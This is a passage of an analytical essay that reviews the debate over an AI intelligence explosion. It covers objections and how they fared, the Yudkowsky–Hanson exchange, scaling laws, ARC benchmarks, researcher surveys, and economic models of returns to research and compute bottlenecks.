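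Muehlhauser's list of objections to an intelligence explosion was not strong, and readers told him so. Many of the objections were short remarks by well-known technologists, such as Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, and Gordon Moore of Moore's Law. One reader called it "the kid version of this page" and asked where the good arguments were. Another suggested the title "Criticisms of Criticisms of intelligence explosion". A third disliked seeing a reply under every objection, because it looked as if Muehlhauser would print only objections he could answer. The list also omitted the objection that one commenter considered the most important, that each gain in intelligence may be harder to get than the last.

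Sceptics made more specific objections in the following years. In *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a thread on the community site MetaFilter, someone said that chess software had become better than people at chess but still did nothing else. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, wrote that many smart people thought superhuman AI was very far away because nobody had produced anything close to human creativity. He thought they might be wrong, but agreed that the previous 40 years had brought little progress on learning or creativity.

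The blog of Princeton's CITP, a centre for technology policy, argued, as people had in the 2008 debate, that exponential growth does not have to cause an explosion. Its main example was computing power, which had grown by about 60 percent a year for decades, roughly ten-billion-fold in total, but had affected society only gradually.

### Sorting the objections

The table sorts these objections, and a few from earlier sections, under four labels:

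- **Refuted:** the objection held that machines could not do something, or that a method would not work, and events have shown otherwise.
- **Quietly dropped:** nothing has disproved it, but well-known critics no longer rely on it.
- **Restated:** critics have replaced the original claim with a different one that supports the same conclusion.
- **Still standing:** critics can still make roughly the original claim, and no event has contradicted it.

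The first thirteen rows are Muehlhauser's list.

| Objection | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The world already has billions of general intelligences, so AI is nothing special (David Deutsch) | Restated | Critics now say that AI is powerful but that society will absorb it slowly, like other technologies |
| Machines need training and experience, which take time (Hawkins) | Restated | Training does take enormous amounts of data, but every copy of a model shares the result. Critics now point to slow experiments and long training runs |
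| Intelligence has hard limits (Hawkins) | Still standing | Both sides accept this, but the physical limits seem very distant |
| AI won't be malevolent (Hawkins, John Casti) | Still standing | Muehlhauser agreed. He feared that AI would kill people as a side effect |
| If an explosion were possible, we would have seen one (T. J. Rodgers) | Quietly dropped | Critics now argue about how AI research works |
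| Humanity will destroy itself first (Gordon Bell) | Quietly dropped | This was most plausible when AI seemed far away |
| It belongs to science fiction (Steven Pinker) | Quietly dropped | Pinker stayed sceptical, but moved on to other arguments |
| A machine would also need to handle objects (Moore) | Still standing | People still build the chips and data centres, though this matters less for an explosion in software |
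| No machine can match the human mind (J. R. Lucas, John Searle) | Quietly dropped | The debate is now about what AI can do, whether or not it understands anything |
| There is too much theory and too little evidence (a LessWrong user) | Restated | METR and the AI companies now measure AI's effect on research, and critics dispute what the figures mean |
| People will keep up by using the AI's own advances (the LessWrong user rwallace) | Still standing | Rival companies have stayed close together so far |
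| A sudden jump requires lopsided abilities, which computers lack (rwallace) | Restated | AI's abilities turned out to be very lopsided. Christiano argues instead that companies leave few easy gains unmade |
| No small set of insights will improve a mind across the board (Hanson) | Restated | Bigger models got better at nearly everything. Hanson now asks how lumpy progress is |
| Design is exponentially hard (Hacker News, 2010) | Restated | The argument no longer needs P ≠ NP, only evidence that improvements get harder to find |
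| Chess software does nothing but chess (2014) | Refuted | A single language model can write programs, proofs and letters |
| Machines show nothing close to human creativity (2015) | Refuted in mathematics | AI refuted a hypothesis about algorithms that experts had failed to settle for 27 years |
| Neural networks have nothing to tweak, short of retraining on more data (Cegłowski, 2016) | Refuted | More data worked, and so did new designs and training methods |
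| There is no general intelligence to increase (Chollet, 2017) | Restated | Chollet went on to measure how well machines adapt to new tasks |
| AI systems can't solve unfamiliar puzzles (ARC, from 2019) | Refuted | The best score on the second version rose from 3 to 95.8 percent in 18 months |
| Exponential growth need not be an explosion (Princeton) | Still standing | Progress has sped up, but nobody has shown that it will keep speeding up |

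Progress has not cleanly refuted any of the original thirteen objections. Most were too vague to refute, or were about a machine that still does not exist. The four refuted objections all came later, and each claimed that machines could not do something specific. They were reasons to doubt that AI would become capable, which an intelligence explosion requires, but none was about what happens once AI starts improving AI.

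"Quietly dropped" is the loosest label, because people still make all of these arguments in comment threads. In June 2026 one Hacker News user maintained that no arrangement of matter can replicate a soul, and another described the ideas behind the AI boom as insane science fiction. Pinker is one critic who moved on from an older objection. In 2011 Muehlhauser quoted him listing domed cities and jet-packs as futures that never arrived. Years later, Hanania published an email exchange with him in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. Pinker was still unconvinced, but the conversation had started from an article about diminishing returns to intelligence.

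The complaint about evidence got 18 votes on LessWrong, one fewer than the list. Muehlhauser added it to the list and conceded that the available evidence was old and incomplete. Another commenter, Shmi, called a prediction several decades ahead with no clear milestones "equivalent to a wild guess", and compared it to a prediction in a 1966 radio programme that people would control the weather by 2000.

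In reply, a reader named magfrump proposed eleven milestones, including a program that learns chess by playing itself, one that learns it without being told the rules, automatic bug fixing, and chatbots that win at Turing tests. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached the first in 2017 and its MuZero reached the second in 2019. Language models have since reached the other two. Someone else in the thread wanted to see software that could discover and prove interesting theorems, and noted that no software could prove anything like Fermat's Last Theorem. This was a fair request in 2011, and AI has now met it. But these milestones were for general AI, and nobody in the exchange proposed one for the explosion itself, such as AI research speeding up at a certain rate.

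### What a Go program proved

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, was the first result that both sides of the 2008 debate argued over. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played at random at first. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search then looked ahead and usually found better ones. Training adjusted the network to suggest those better moves before any search, which improved the next search. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol.

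In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Hanson had attributed most of a mind's ability to accumulated content in their earlier debate, but AlphaGo Zero played better than its predecessor without using centuries of human knowledge about Go. Its design was also simpler, with one network instead of two. Yudkowsky added that one laboratory had built the program mostly by itself, which did not fit Hanson's picture of every AI needing many parts from many specialist firms.

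Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than any person, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions from a little matrix arithmetic. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted it was anywhere near the last one a human-level AI would need.

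Hanson was right that one more tool need not bring general AI close, especially a tool for a game that a program can practise by itself. But the result weakened his claim about content, because it showed that, in at least one field, a good learning method could replace everything people had written down.

Language models later made the verdict less clear. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content, and AlphaGo Zero's approach would not have produced them. But nobody enters the facts by hand, as Hanson's favourite project, Cyc, required. A fairly simple general design extracts them from the text, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Neither man predicted this combination in 2008.

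AlphaGo Zero is also a small working example of a self-improving loop. It went from random play to superhuman play in days, and then its gains slowed sharply. Yudkowsky could cite the rapid rise, and Hanson could cite the slowdown.

### Scaling

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. If *C* is the computing power used in training, and the designer divides it well between a bigger model and more text, they found that the loss *L* follows

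*L* ∝ *C*^−0.05

Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The returns diminish steeply, but the curve held over a huge range, so a company could predict a model's loss before building it.

It could not as easily predict what the model would be able to do. GPT-3, from the same year, had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many adjustable numbers, 175 billion in all. It could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

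GPT-3 weakened several objections at once. Cegłowski had treated retraining on more data as hardly worth considering. The MetaFilter commenter's point about chess no longer applied to the leading AI systems. MIRI's 2017 reply to Cegłowski had argued that people did not evolve separate brain modules for marine engineering or particle physics, so whatever lets them build submarines must have developed for other purposes. GPT-3 gave that argument some support from outside biology, because training on one task had produced many abilities.

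Scaling weakened the case against powerful AI, but GPT-3 was not evidence for an intelligence explosion. People designed it, and it did not help to build its successor. Its success came from spending more on chips, which strengthened the case for a compute bottleneck by suggesting that progress depends heavily on something an AI can't get just by thinking.

Some critics also said the scores didn't measure what mattered. In a Hacker News thread about *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reader asked why robots were still bad at handling objects in untidy places, which any animal can do, and noted that machine learning had not helped much. The reader thought the missing piece might be the next big advance after neural networks. Moore's objection from 2011 still stood after the first wave of scaling.

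### Tests that machines were supposed to fail

An objection is harder for events to refute when its main term is undefined. In the comments on *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), a Slate Star Codex post, Dan Simon complained that whenever he asked what "intelligence" meant, people said that everyone knew. He compared this to worrying about "Yeti risk", which makes sense only to someone who already believes in Yetis. Another commenter replied that people who dislike the idea of AI are tempted to define away any success it might have. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, on Twitter, Rao claimed that there are no general intelligences and that the people who most believe in them tend to think they are the smartest people around.

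Chollet's ARC puzzles were more useful because machines could pass or fail them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy. Early language models did terribly, which fitted the suspicion that they only repeated what they had read.

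OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version of ARC-AGI in December 2024, five years after the benchmark's release. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that o3 scored 3 percent on a harder version. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent on that version, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

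The third version replaced the grids with interactive environments that the player must figure out by trial and error. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all of them, while the best models scored below 1 percent. Eight months later, Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. The first version lasted about five years, the second about 20 months, and the third perhaps eight months, depending on which setup counts.

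The claim that language models can't adapt to unfamiliar problems is therefore false, at least for problems of this kind. The scores probably overstate how well the models would cope with something entirely new, because companies try to score well on famous benchmarks and the 30-point gap between two setups is large. The scores also provide very little evidence about a takeoff, since a model can solve every ARC puzzle and still be a poor judge of which experiment to run next.

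### What the believers got wrong

The same labels fit the claims of people who expected an explosion. Early on, they pictured a small team's seed AI rewriting its own code. Instead, companies with thousands of employees trained huge networks in data centres costing billions of dollars. As someone wrote in the June 2026 thread on the Idle Words talk, "You just need a ridiculous amount of money." The networks were highly capable well before they could do much to improve themselves.

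The idea of a seed AI led people to expect abilities in the wrong order. In the 2011 discussion under *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a reader argued that poor language software was not good evidence that AI was far off, since a seed AI might begin without language and add it after a few rounds of self-improvement. Language instead came early, and most other abilities came with it.

Muehlhauser also suggested that a sudden jump was possible because the world was accumulating vast computing power without knowing the algorithms for general intelligence. Whoever found them would have plenty of idle hardware to run them on. But the algorithms that worked used all the chips companies could buy. Another commenter in the 2026 thread thought the shortage of computing power was now the main obstacle to a hard takeoff. If someone told Claude to train a hundred improved versions of itself and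 then have the best three repeat the process, the commenter argued, it would soon run out.

Yudkowsky has conceded part of this. In a September 2021 comment he wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson. But he concluded that reality can be more extreme than his own confident predictions, which is the opposite of the lesson his critics wanted him to draw. His conclusion is reasonable about timing, since he had underestimated how soon machines would become capable, but it does not support the mechanism he had described.

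Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, challenged Yudkowsky's account of recursive self-improvement in a conversation that Ngo summarized in *3rd discussion*. Ngo argued that Yudkowsky had relied on this one powerful abstraction and neglected how messy such things become in the real world. In Ngo's view, this had led Yudkowsky to expect a leap from weak to strong self-improvement, with little time in between for people to learn and prepare. Yudkowsky answered that he had never claimed AI would reach human-level generality through self-improvement, so other routes to powerful AI were not strong evidence against his view.

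Yudkowsky's answer is hard to reconcile with the emphasis of the 2008 posts, though those posts did expect human programmers to get the AI most of the way. Under the four labels, the claim about a small team and a self-editing program counts as restated, because believers now expect a large company's models to do its researchers' jobs.

Ngo also asked for predictions that someone could check. Yudkowsky said he expected AI to kill everyone before companies sold self-driving cars commercially. He was wrong, since Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). He also said he would not be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation, because nobody needs a regulator's permission to release one. Elon Musk's xAI launched one in July 2025. Yudkowsky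 did not think an AI could design a system to make two strawberries, identical down to their cells, without the world ending, and that prediction remains open.

### The same talk, ten years apart

Hacker News users discussed Cegłowski's talk in December 2016 and again in June 2026, which makes for a small natural experiment. The first time, it received more than 800 points and 580 comments. Programmers and technology writers elsewhere were enthusiastic too. In *Four short links*, Torkington (2016) wrote on the publisher O'Reilly's site, "It's all my favorite part." Boing Boing (2016) agreed with Cegłowski that superintelligence was a "fundamentally evidence-free" idea that had taken hold of brilliant people. In May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, a web developer in Iceland linked to Idle Words with the note "From 2016. Still accurate".

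A user called thoughtpeddler reposted the talk on 1 June 2026. The post had 114 points after six hours and eventually drew about 160 comments. Several people rejected Cegłowski's arguments one by one. One wrote "this didn't age well" about his argument based on the state of AI in 2016. Another pointed out that cat owners do get their cats into carriers, and someone replied that zoo keepers spend months training tigers to walk into one for food. Few commenters defended the talk's technical arguments. Its admirers mostly praised what Cegłowski said about people, such as his comparison of AI to a god and his warning that the public would turn against technology leaders who manipulated it.

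One sceptic in the thread placed recursive self-improvement "in the same league as perpetual motion" and asked how an AI could keep improving the algorithms for multiplying matrices. Others replied that most progress had come from new network designs and training methods, and that perpetual motion, unlike self-improvement, is physically impossible. Another sceptic doubted that models trained on human writing could get beyond human level. Someone replied that MuZero had learned its games without human examples. A third sceptic expected that any self-improving system would have to wait for the physical world at some point. By 2026 these commenters were arguing about what limits self-improvement, and few of them still questioned whether computers could do impressive things.

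The difference in comment counts is weak evidence. The smaller thread may only reflect less interest in a ten-year-old talk than in a new one, or fewer hours on the front page. The same text drew 248 comments in November 2018. Different people took part each time, and by 2026 many programmers used AI every day and some feared for their jobs. About 25 of the 2026 comments are about whether people can outrun cheetahs and horses, and another 20 are about a video game. The change in the arguments is better evidence, but it comes from a few dozen people who chose to comment.

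### What AI researchers thought

Surveys reach people who would never comment on such a thread. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013 and published it as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to four groups: participants in two sets of AI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. They received answers from 170 of the 549 people contacted. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked how likely it was that another machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of the first such machine, and within 30 years.

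The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for 30, compared with 5 and 50 percent among the most cited authors. The 10 percent figure is the probability that the median expert gave, though some LessWrong readers took it to mean that a tenth of experts expected a very fast takeoff. The sample also leaned towards believers, since 72 of the 170 respondents had attended conferences on general AI and only 29 of the 100 most cited authors replied.

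AI Impacts asked about the feedback loop itself. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of 1,634 responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reports the results. Each question went to only part of the sample. One asked how likely it was that a particular argument was broadly correct. The argument was that if AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that in less than five years this could make progress more than ten times faster.

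| Answer in 2016 | Share |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Exactly half gave the argument at least an even chance. In late 2023, AI Impacts repeated the question in a much larger survey of people who had published at six leading venues. About 15 percent of those invited responded, for a total of 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 53 percent chose one of the top three answers.

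That is a small change, given that ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. The same researchers moved their forecasts much more. In the 2022 survey, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, and in the 2023 survey they moved that date to 2047. So progress had persuaded many of them that capable AI was closer, but had hardly affected their opinion of the explosion argument.

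The surveys have limits besides the low response rates. The question assumes that AI already does nearly all research, so someone who thinks that will never happen can still call the argument likely. A tenfold speed-up would also fall short of a runaway if progress then held at that rate. And the respondents answered before METR or the companies had published any measurements of how much AI was speeding up AI research.

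## Whether improvements get harder faster than AI gets better

Muehlhauser's 2011 list of objections left out the argument that each gain in intelligence may be harder to get than the last. That argument has outlasted most of the ones he included. A sceptic can accept that AI will one day do all AI research and still expect progress to slow, because the problems may get harder faster than the AI gets better at solving them.

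### Naam's square rule

Naam made an early numerical argument for this in 2014, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, by comparing designing a mind to simulating molecules. Computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since chemists began running such simulations in the 1950s, but the problem was still hard. Exact calculations are infeasible for more than a few electrons, and even with the fastest approximations, the work grows with the square of the size of the problem. Naam supposed that designing intelligence might be similar. In the first version of the post, he concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

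The 70 percent figure assumes that designing a mind of intelligence *L* takes an ability of *L*². A designer with an ability of 2 can then reach only √2, or about 1.41, which is 70 percent of 2. Under the same rule, the team, with an ability of 1, could reach only 1, so it could never have built the AI in the example.

Naam later corrected the figures. If a team of ability 1 built an AI of ability 2, then a designer of ability *D* must be able to build one of ability 2√*D*. The AI can then build a successor at 2.83, about 40 percent better than itself. That successor can build one at 3.36, a gain of 19 percent, and the series levels off at 4, twice the ability of the first AI.

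Even in the corrected version, every AI starts from scratch and has only as much time as the original team had. Real researchers build on earlier findings, and a machine that can't reach some level this year can keep working on it next year.

### The general case

Suppose that reaching level *L* takes *L*^*k* units of work in total, and that an AI at level *L* works at a speed proportional to *L*. (This *k* measures difficulty and is unrelated to the *k* in the chain-reaction model.) Each doubling of the level then takes 2^*k* times as much work as the previous doubling, but the AI works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(*k* − 1) times as long.

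In symbols, if *W* is the total work and *c* is a constant, then *W* = *L*^*k* and d*W*/d*t* = *cL*. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d*L*/d*t* = (*c*/*k*) *L*^(2 − *k*)

This is Ord's growth formula with *p* = 2 − *k*. Doubling the total work raises the level by 1/*k* doublings, so the returns to research are *r* = 1/*k*. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

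| *k* | *r* | Years for each doubling | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 … | Runaway, reaching infinity within 3.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 … | Faster than a straight line, slower than exponential |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | A straight line |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1, 4, 16, 64 … | Slower than a straight line |

Naam's square rule is the case where *k* is 2. Once research accumulates, the AI keeps improving past a doubling, but only linearly. So Naam was wrong about the ceiling but right that there is no takeoff in this case. He also wrote that a takeoff requires difficulty to rise linearly or very nearly so, which is close to what the table shows.

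His example was Intel, where tens of thousands of people, using perhaps millions of processors, designed better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. The time per doubling stayed roughly constant. That looks like the second row, but the chip industry also kept hiring, so its *k* must have been above 1. The same seems to be true elsewhere, since steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has needed more and more research effort. AI software could be different, because improving it also adds more researchers.

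The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that believers in the singularity rely on implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had overcome the case for doubting those assumptions.

An *r* below 1 rules out a runaway but not a very large jump. Suppose the square rule holds and today's software took ten years of human work. AI then takes over the research, starting at a hundred times the human pace and speeding up as it improves. If nothing else gets in the way, the software becomes six times as good after one year and eleven times as good after two. People working at their old pace would have improved it by about 5 percent in the first year. By the table's standard, progress would be slowing down, though it wouldn't seem that way to people living through it.

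### Twice as good at what?

All of this requires a unit for *L*. Researchers at Forethought usually measure it by efficiency, meaning how little computing power the software needs for a given result. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which do twice as much work. Ord points out that this describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, since the model adds researchers without making them cleverer. He thinks the model may still be useful as a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

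Intelligence has no agreed scale, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. Ord gives the example of a chess program that gains 100 points a year on the Elo scale, which chess players use. Its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 every year. Lewis (2026) makes the same complaint about every measure of AI in *General capability*, arguing that no test has points that always mean the same amount of improvement, the way a degree on a thermometer always means the same rise in temperature. The claim that "difficulty rises with the square of intelligence" therefore has no definite meaning until someone says how to measure intelligence.

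### Estimates of *r*

With efficiency as the measure, people can at least estimate *r*. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast research effort had grown. They used evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science for the first, and the number of human researchers for the second. They concluded that the software had probably improved faster than the effort had grown, so *r* was probably above 1. If so, AI that could do all the research might create dramatically better AI within months, on the chips it already had.

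Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of yearly effort gives an estimate of *r*. This works because, if yearly effort grows by a steady percentage, total effort to date eventually grows by the same percentage. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, *r* is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

The inputs are very uncertain, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures. In one estimate, the efficiency of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, triples every year. In another, the efficiency of the whole process of building a model rises tenfold, and a third finds only a 1.5-fold gain for pretraining small models. Staff at the frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The values of *r* below follow from those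 figures.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* if effort doubles yearly (staff, low) | *r* if effort triples (staff, high) | *r* if effort grows 3.3-fold (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Counting only researchers, as Eth and Davidson did, gives a higher *r* than also counting the chips those researchers use. Cunningham and colleagues say effort should be measured as an average over people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, weighted by what a company spends on each. They found no public data on running those AI systems.

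Davidson raised another problem in November 2026. Some algorithms help little in small models and a great deal in large ones. One possible example is mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. In recent years companies have discovered such methods and then trained much bigger models with them, which makes the methods look better than they did when they were new. During a software explosion the chips would stay the same, so new methods would not get this added benefit from scale.

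*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 operations, the old ones could match it with 2.5 × 10^25, so the new algorithms are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

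Davidson expects the real bias to be small, because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months, and their computing power doesn't grow much in that time. In his example, however, the correction lowers *r* by about a quarter, enough to turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9. So how companies measure efficiency could determine whether the estimate is above or below 1.

### The loop as it is now

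The test of whether *r* is above 1 applies once AI does all the research. While AI does only part of it, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

- how many percent AI's capabilities rise when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient;
- how many percent research effort rises when those capabilities rise by 1 percent;
- how many percent algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 percent, which is *r*.

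If the product is above 1, progress speeds up even when the company adds no people or chips. In Forethought's model of full automation, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the workforce, so the other two numbers multiply to 1 and the product equals *r*.

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the loop's strength. They measured AI's capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on engineers' reports since coding agents appeared, they estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent. The loop would therefore have to be about 1.7 times as strong as it is to sustain itself, and they think it has been getting stronger.

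Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the loop needs to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. The post appeared on the economics blog Noahpinion on 27 September, the day before GovAI's paper. Naam credits the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* in a chart, so the disagreement is probably over the numbers that go into the equations rather than the equations themselves. By both estimates, the loop is too weak for now. A few better AI models might be enough if it needs to be only 1.7 times as strong, but almost certainly not if it needs to be ten times as strong.

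Neither figure is reliable. The 9 percent depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and METR's trial showed how wrong such reports can be. Naam wrote that he could easily be mistaken, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

His most interesting argument is that companies have kept up the pace of progress only by spending exponentially more on research. They can't triple their staff and chips every year forever. When that growth slows, better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing too, and only what AI contributes beyond that would speed progress up.

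Naam also saw no sign of a runaway in the data. Progress has accelerated to some extent. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's assessment, published five weeks after Naam's post, found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But a company can double its speed once without a self-sustaining loop. It may have found a better way of training, bought more chips, or used AI to do the easiest part of the work.

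The last of these would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI is good at making only one of them cheaper. Even if the cost of that stage falls to nothing, the total cost only halves. Progress is fast for a while, then stalls until someone improves the other stage. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with the basic design of new models.

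Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, was agnostic about whether improvements get harder faster than AI gets better. He wasn't sure how much the question mattered in practice, because he expected the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way.

### Time around the loop

The formulas treat improvement as continuous, but an AI can't help build the model two generations ahead until the next one has been trained. The 2013 post *Why AI may not foom* had raised the question of timing, and Ord worked out its implications. He calls the length of one cycle the *generation time*.

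Suppose an AI starts at level 1 and in each generation gains the square of its current level. Its levels are then 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. If a generation takes three months, the AI is 1,806 times as capable after a year. In the corresponding continuous formula, with *p* equal to 2, its level reaches infinity after three months. Ord showed that if the generation time is fixed, the level stays finite at every date, however large the gains are, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date.

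Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generations keep getting shorter, and quickly enough. If they last a year, then half a year, then a quarter, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a small fixed gain per generation adds up to infinity. But if they last a year, then a half, then a third, the total time has no limit, so growth never reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. He concludes that if AI does grow faster than exponentially, its growth will usually keep speeding up without reaching infinity in a finite time.

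This corrects the mathematics but offers little reassurance, because an AI that improves 1,806-fold in a year has exploded by any ordinary standard. The practical question is how short a generation can get. Eth and Davidson list training time as one of the two main obstacles to a software explosion, since each new model could take months to train. They answer that more efficient algorithms also shorten training. That is true if a company keeps the model the same size, but companies have often used the savings to train a bigger one.

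### Running out of chips

The other main obstacle on Eth and Davidson's list is the compute bottleneck. The science-fiction writer William Hertling made an early estimate of its effect in a 2014 reply to Naam. He imagined a first AI that needs 10,000 computers to run and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Testing each idea takes ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour to check that nothing else has got worse. With no spare computers to test several ideas at once, one round takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. Hertling still expected AI to transform the world, but by spreading, because twenty years of hardware progress would let the same AI run on a single computer.

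Companies avoid much of this delay by testing ideas on small models first. How well this works depends on how well the results carry over to large models, and the current dispute begins with that question.

Shulman and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg had made the opposite case in 2010. Like Muehlhauser a year later, they expected a fast takeoff if software was the last missing piece, because there would be plenty of idle computers. If it was hardware instead, they expected the first AI to need the most expensive computers available, and growth would be limited until there were more of them.

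Chips turned out to be scarce, but part of the argument still holds because running one copy of a large model takes far less computing power than training it. But a workforce like GovAI's 20 million AI researchers would still have to share the company's chips with its own experiments.

How much that matters depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. The table shows how much more research a laboratory would get from extra researchers if its chips stayed the same and the two inputs had equal weight in the standard formula.

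| σ | 100 times the researchers | A million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the research | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | About 250,000 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from what companies buy. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that they could easily replace people with computing power, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

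Whitfill and Wu then changed only their assumption about what researchers need, from a certain amount of computing power to a certain number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, on this reading because people can't replace experiments. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

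So the same purchases support either answer, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If σ is below 1, a software explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since people could then have caused an explosion without AI.

The data can't settle the question. Few companies publish how they use their chips, so Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that all four companies had always spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training. As they acknowledge, this assumption holds constant the number of large experiments, which the second version needs to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that is closer to the reverse, with 90 percent of research and development computing going to experiments and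 10 percent to final training runs. The two sources may separate research from training differently, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

The choice of formula also affects how people read METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the company's acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) lowers that to less than half, using a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46 percent faster, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and those chips account for some of the acceleration. Tadepalli adds that this strengthens the case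 for regulating the computing power that companies use for research.

### Kaplan's account

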